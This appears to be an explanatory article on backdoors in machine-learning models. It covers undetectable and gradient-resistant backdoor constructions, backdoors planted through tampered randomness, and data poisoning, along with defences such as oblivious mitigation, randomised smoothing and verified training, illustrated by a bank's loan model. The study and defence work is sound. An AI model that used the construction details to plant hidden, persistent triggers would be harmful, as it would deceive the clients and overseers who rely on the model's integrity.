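Undetectability also limits robustness certificates. Suppose the bank has an efficient program that certifies networks as robust and never certifies one that is not. The program must reject the backdoored network. If it accepted honest networks with any noticeable probability, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which contradicts undetectability. It must therefore reject nearly all the honest networks from that procedure too.

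This argument applies to every training procedure when the program inspecting the network can only query it. If the program can also read the weights, the argument applies only where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists. In both cases the argument is about judging a finished network, so it does not show that a client's own robust training would leave the backdoor in place.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

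Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every network N has an equivalent N′ that gives the same output on every input but has a gradient of zero for every loss. N′ has one more layer than N and is larger by at most a constant factor. It takes a majority vote among three copies of N, so changing any single weight cannot change the output. Gradient descent therefore leaves N′ unchanged, however long the client trains and on whatever data.

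The bank would notice the problem as soon as it tried to train such a network, because every weight in N′, unlike in the toy loan model, has a zero gradient, even on applications that the network gets wrong. The bank could also delete two of the three copies and keep the third, which is N itself. If N has ordinary gradients, the bank can then fine-tune it as usual.

The proof uses units that output 0 or 1 depending on whether a sum passes a threshold. Even without the vote, such units have a zero gradient almost everywhere, so networks trained by gradient descent use smoother ones.

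Several of the client's other options also fall outside the theorem:

- **Adding noise.** Random noise changes many weights at once, so it can change the output of two copies together. If noise makes each copy wrong on an input with an independent probability of 10%, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. At 30%, it is wrong 21.6% of the time. The vote therefore protects the network well against a little noise and poorly against a lot.
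- **Penalising the weights.** Weight decay and FST's penalty depend on the weights directly, so their gradients need not be zero. But the clean loss would still have no gradient to guide the network back to correct answers.
- **Resetting layers.** This produces a different network, to which the theorem no longer applies.
- **Training a new model.** The client can use the supplied network only to label inputs, then train a new network on those labels. Against the signature backdoor, this works almost without fail, because every label that the client can obtain is the one the original network would have given. The new network therefore has nothing from which to learn the backdoor. The client needs many inputs, however, and much of the computing that it hoped to save.

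The signature backdoor is a more realistic danger than N′, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that most natural versions of it also persist. On any input the client can produce, the signature checker's output is negative and a final ReLU turns it into zero, so the checker's weights get no gradient. The rest of the network trains normally, and the client sees nothing unusual. But fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, so it would probably disconnect the checker if applied to the right layer.

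Fine-tuning also cannot remove a backdoor that is built into a network's architecture.

### Can a backdoor be both hidden and persistent?

For a client that can read the weights, the most dangerous backdoor is one that is white-box undetectable and also survives gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues left open the extent to which their white-box backdoors could be made to survive gradient descent.

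Bogdanov and colleagues strengthen the undetectability. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, which means that even a test with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the two kinds of network. The result covers deep networks of the form

F(x) = g(Ax),

where the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range and A is a random matrix that compresses n inputs to m numbers and stays fixed during training. The later layers, g, can be trained freely, as long as small changes in their input never cause very large changes in their output, or the reverse. The supplier chooses A together with a secret vector z, whose entries are all +1 or −1, so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input then changes every entry but hardly affects the output.

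Unlike the trigger in the loan example, this one hides a change from the network but does not let the supplier choose the answer, so it would not by itself turn a refusal into an approval. Under standard assumptions, finding two inputs with such similar outputs is intractable without z. In small tests with n = 100, the length of Az was below 10⁻⁹, while the best vectors that three search algorithms found gave lengths from 0.03 to 0.13.

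No test can achieve more than roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, A compresses n = 784 pixels to m = 256 numbers, which makes this expression about 0.57. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a network of that size, and the researchers leave the exact figure to future work.

This backdoor survives fine-tuning that keeps A fixed and retrains only g, because Az stays almost zero. If the client also trains A, one gradient step on a clean example x changes Az by an amount proportional to x·z. This amount is rarely zero, so the step disturbs the near-perfect cancellation, although a small learning rate may disturb it only slightly. The backdoor in the cosine construction also survives retraining that leaves the random first layer fixed, but neither proof covers a client that trains this layer too.

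*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves that its backdoors are computationally undetectable, and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning gave mixed results. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite a construction for modern image classifiers whose backdoors withstood several defences applied after training. These results make a hidden and persistent backdoor plausible in practice, but a client could still try stronger fine-tuning than the researchers did.

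### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor it cannot detect. The client queries the supplied model f without looking at its weights, and may also draw correctly labelled examples.

They call a procedure a secure mitigation for a family of data distributions if each distribution has a fixed ideal, which is a random choice among clean models that does not depend on f. For every f whose error is at most ε₀, the procedure must meet two conditions:

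1. Its output is almost indistinguishable from a model drawn from the ideal.
2. Its output has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

Because the ideal is the same for every sufficiently accurate f, the client ends up with essentially the same model whether the supplier is honest or dishonest. That model still makes mistakes, but the supplier cannot choose which inputs it gets wrong. The procedure must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the client could ignore f and train one.

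The strictest version measures similarity by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For numerical answers, a weaker version requires only that each answer be within δ of the ideal one.

Plain fine-tuning does not meet this definition in the toy loan model. Networks with v = 0 and v = 10 are equally accurate on clean data. After training on clean data without weight decay, they still give different answers when t = 1.

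The client can check the error of f on held-out examples, as the bank already does. The client generally has to assume that its data belong to the right family.

### Asking a different question

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, so that 37 + 85 gives 22, but is wrong on some inputs. To compute x + y, the client picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. With u = 50, the program returns 87 and 35, whose sum is again 22. The program may get 37 + 85 wrong, but the client gives it that sum only when u is 0 or 85.

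In the example from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the program is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is then at most 45%, so the client repeats the procedure with many values of u and takes the majority answer.

To withstand deliberate errors, the client must scatter its questions randomly, so that each is equally likely to be any possible input, whatever x is. A dishonest supplier could make the program wrong on all 100 questions of the form 37 + u. These are only 0.5% of the 20,000 possible additions and subtractions, but the client asks one of them every time x is 37.

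*Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes a method with this property for polynomials. Let the true labels be a polynomial of degree d in several variables, with all arithmetic modulo a prime number. The client wants the polynomial's value at a point x*.

1. Choose a random direction b, which defines the line x* + tb.
2. Query the supplied model at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1.
3. Find the polynomial in t, of degree at most d, that passes through these answers, and take its value at t = 0.

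The last step works because a polynomial in several variables becomes a polynomial in t alone along any line, and t = 0 corresponds to the point x*.

The polynomial x₁x₂ + x₁ modulo 1009 has degree 2 and equals 24 at (4, 5), but the supplier has made the model return 900 there. To recover the true value without querying (4, 5), the client draws the direction (2, 3) and queries the model at (4, 5) + t(2, 3) for t = 1, 2 and 3. These points are (6, 8), (8, 11) and (10, 14), and the model returns 54, 96 and 150. For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at t = 0 is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third, which gives 162 − 288 + 150 = 24.

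Since b is random, each queried point on its own is equally likely to be any input. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs (one in nine here), all d + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the procedure with new lines and taking the majority answer makes failure rare. To control the answer at even one point, the supplier would have to corrupt the model's answers on more than a ninth of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

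### Linear, polynomial and Fourier-heavy labels

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three families of labels, all with inputs spread uniformly over their domain. The client gets one safe answer at a time in the first two rows of the table and a complete new model in the last row.

| Labels close to | What the client uses | Accuracy the supplied model needs |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n inputs | Queries, whose number does not depend on n | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs, for answers within δ |
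| A polynomial of degree d | Queries, whose number grows in proportion to d | Within δ divided by a factor of order (nd²)^d on most inputs |
| A Fourier-heavy function | Queries and some labelled examples | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² |

Learning a linear function of n variables from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n, and a polynomial would take far more. Starting from the supplied model greatly reduces the number needed, but that model must already be very accurate. For a linear function of 100 variables, getting answers within 1 unit of the correct value requires a supplied model that is within 0.0005 on most inputs.

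The reason is geometric. For real numbers, the client again queries points on a line through x*, each uniformly distributed on its own. In a ball with 100 dimensions, a uniformly random point lies within half the radius of the centre with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If x* is at the centre, the queried points are almost always near the edge, and extending the line back to the centre magnifies small errors. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method that also uses labelled examples reduces the growth in error for linear functions from order n to order n^0.9. It also stops the supplier from shifting the average answer up or down.

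For polynomials, some growth is unavoidable if the client must recover the true value from queries alone. The polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) is 1 at the centre of the ball but almost 0 nearly everywhere else. A supplied model that always returns 0 is therefore accurate on most inputs, and the client cannot learn anything about the value at the centre by querying it.

The Fourier result concerns inputs of n values, each +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a subset of the values. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every nonzero weight in this sum has absolute value at least τ. Shallow decision trees are one example.

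The client uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries f to find the parities with large weights. It then estimates those weights from clean examples and discards f. If τ is 0.3, and both f and the true Fourier-heavy function have a mean squared error of at most (0.3/6)² = 0.0025 on the labels, then each weight in f differs from the true weight by at most 2√0.0025 = 0.1. Parities in the true function therefore have weights of at least 0.2 in f, and all others have at most 0.1. A cutoff of 0.15 gives the same list for every f this accurate, so the supplier cannot influence the list or the estimates made from clean examples.

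This takes polynomial time for decision trees of depth log n, but researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples alone.

The bank could not use this result because its model is wrong on 8% of applications. For yes-or-no labels, the supplied model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)², which is never above 0.7% because τ cannot exceed 1. The result also requires uniformly distributed inputs, and loan applications are not uniformly distributed. For images and text, nobody knows a suitable structure, and Vafa and colleagues list whether natural language has one as an open question.

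### Why no method works for all data

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that some assumption about the data is necessary. Suppose a query-based mitigation worked for every data distribution. The client could collect a large enough set of labelled examples, treat that set as the entire distribution and use it to answer the mitigation's queries. The resulting model would also be accurate on the real distribution, because a large sample resembles its source. The client would have succeeded without the supplied model, so in general querying that model cannot save the client much.

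They add a lower bound for the case where each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs has an independent random label, so knowing some labels does not help to predict the others. A mitigation that uses k examples and q queries to the supplied model, with k and q each at most 2ⁿ/4, can do no better than store the k + q labels and guess the rest. A client without the model can do as well with about 2(k + q) random examples, since on average at least half of these will be distinct inputs. Access to the model therefore reduces the total number of labels needed by at most about a factor of two.

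Real labels have some structure, so this bound does not show that defending an image classifier is hopeless. The bound also assumes that the client only sends queries. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) used cryptographic obfuscation to obtain a similar negative result for a client that sees the weights.

Their model differs in other ways, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain. The attacker chooses the data distribution and the true labelling rule, but the input that the client must classify is random. The client must recover the true answer without any examples whose labels it can trust. Defence is possible in some of these cases and impossible in others. The bank's position mixes the two models. It has trustworthy labels and faces applicants who choose their inputs, as in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, but it can also read the weights.

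### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how the client uses it. For each input, the client adds random Gaussian noise many times, with standard deviation σ, and takes the most common answer. Vafa and colleagues give a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which guarantees that the smoothed answer stays the same within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

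where p is the probability of the most common answer under noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. This holds for any network, including one with a backdoor, so a trigger that moves this input by less than 0.64 cannot change its answer.

A larger trigger may still work. Raising σ widens the protection but blurs the network's ordinary decisions, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that a supplier who knows σ can plan a trigger that exceeds the limit. A stable answer can also be wrong if the supplier has corrupted the network's answers throughout the neighbourhood of one applicant's data, because the answers for the noisy copies are then wrong too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that this corruption need not noticeably lower overall accuracy. Smoothing queries the network only near x*, where the supplier may have tampered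 with it, while their method spreads its queries over the whole domain.

### Checking the training itself

A client could instead require the supplier to prove that it trained the network honestly. Cryptography offers short proofs that someone ran a computation correctly, and these can keep the details private. If the client wants to keep its training data secret, the two parties can also train the network jointly, using a protocol that prevents the supplier from seeing the data or departing from the agreed procedure.

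The proof has to cover the random numbers as well as the algorithm and the data, because the cosine backdoor can be planted by tampering with the randomness alone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the supplier prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also requires an agreed training algorithm, which the bank may be unable to specify, since it hired the supplier partly for the supplier's expertise.

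A simpler check is to repeat the training. The bank could give several suppliers the same data, code and random numbers, then compare the weights they return. If at least one supplier is honest, any tampering will make the weights differ. The bank pays for every run, and the runs must match exactly, which is difficult on parallel hardware because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Or the bank could have three suppliers train models independently and take a majority vote on each application, so that a trigger planted by one dishonest supplier changes only one vote.

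None of these checks makes poisoned data safe. Vafa and colleagues note that secure computation can force a supplier to follow the training procedure but not to use truthful data. A client with only 5% of the training set has to get the rest from someone else, and if those examples contain a backdoor, every model trained honestly on them will learn it.
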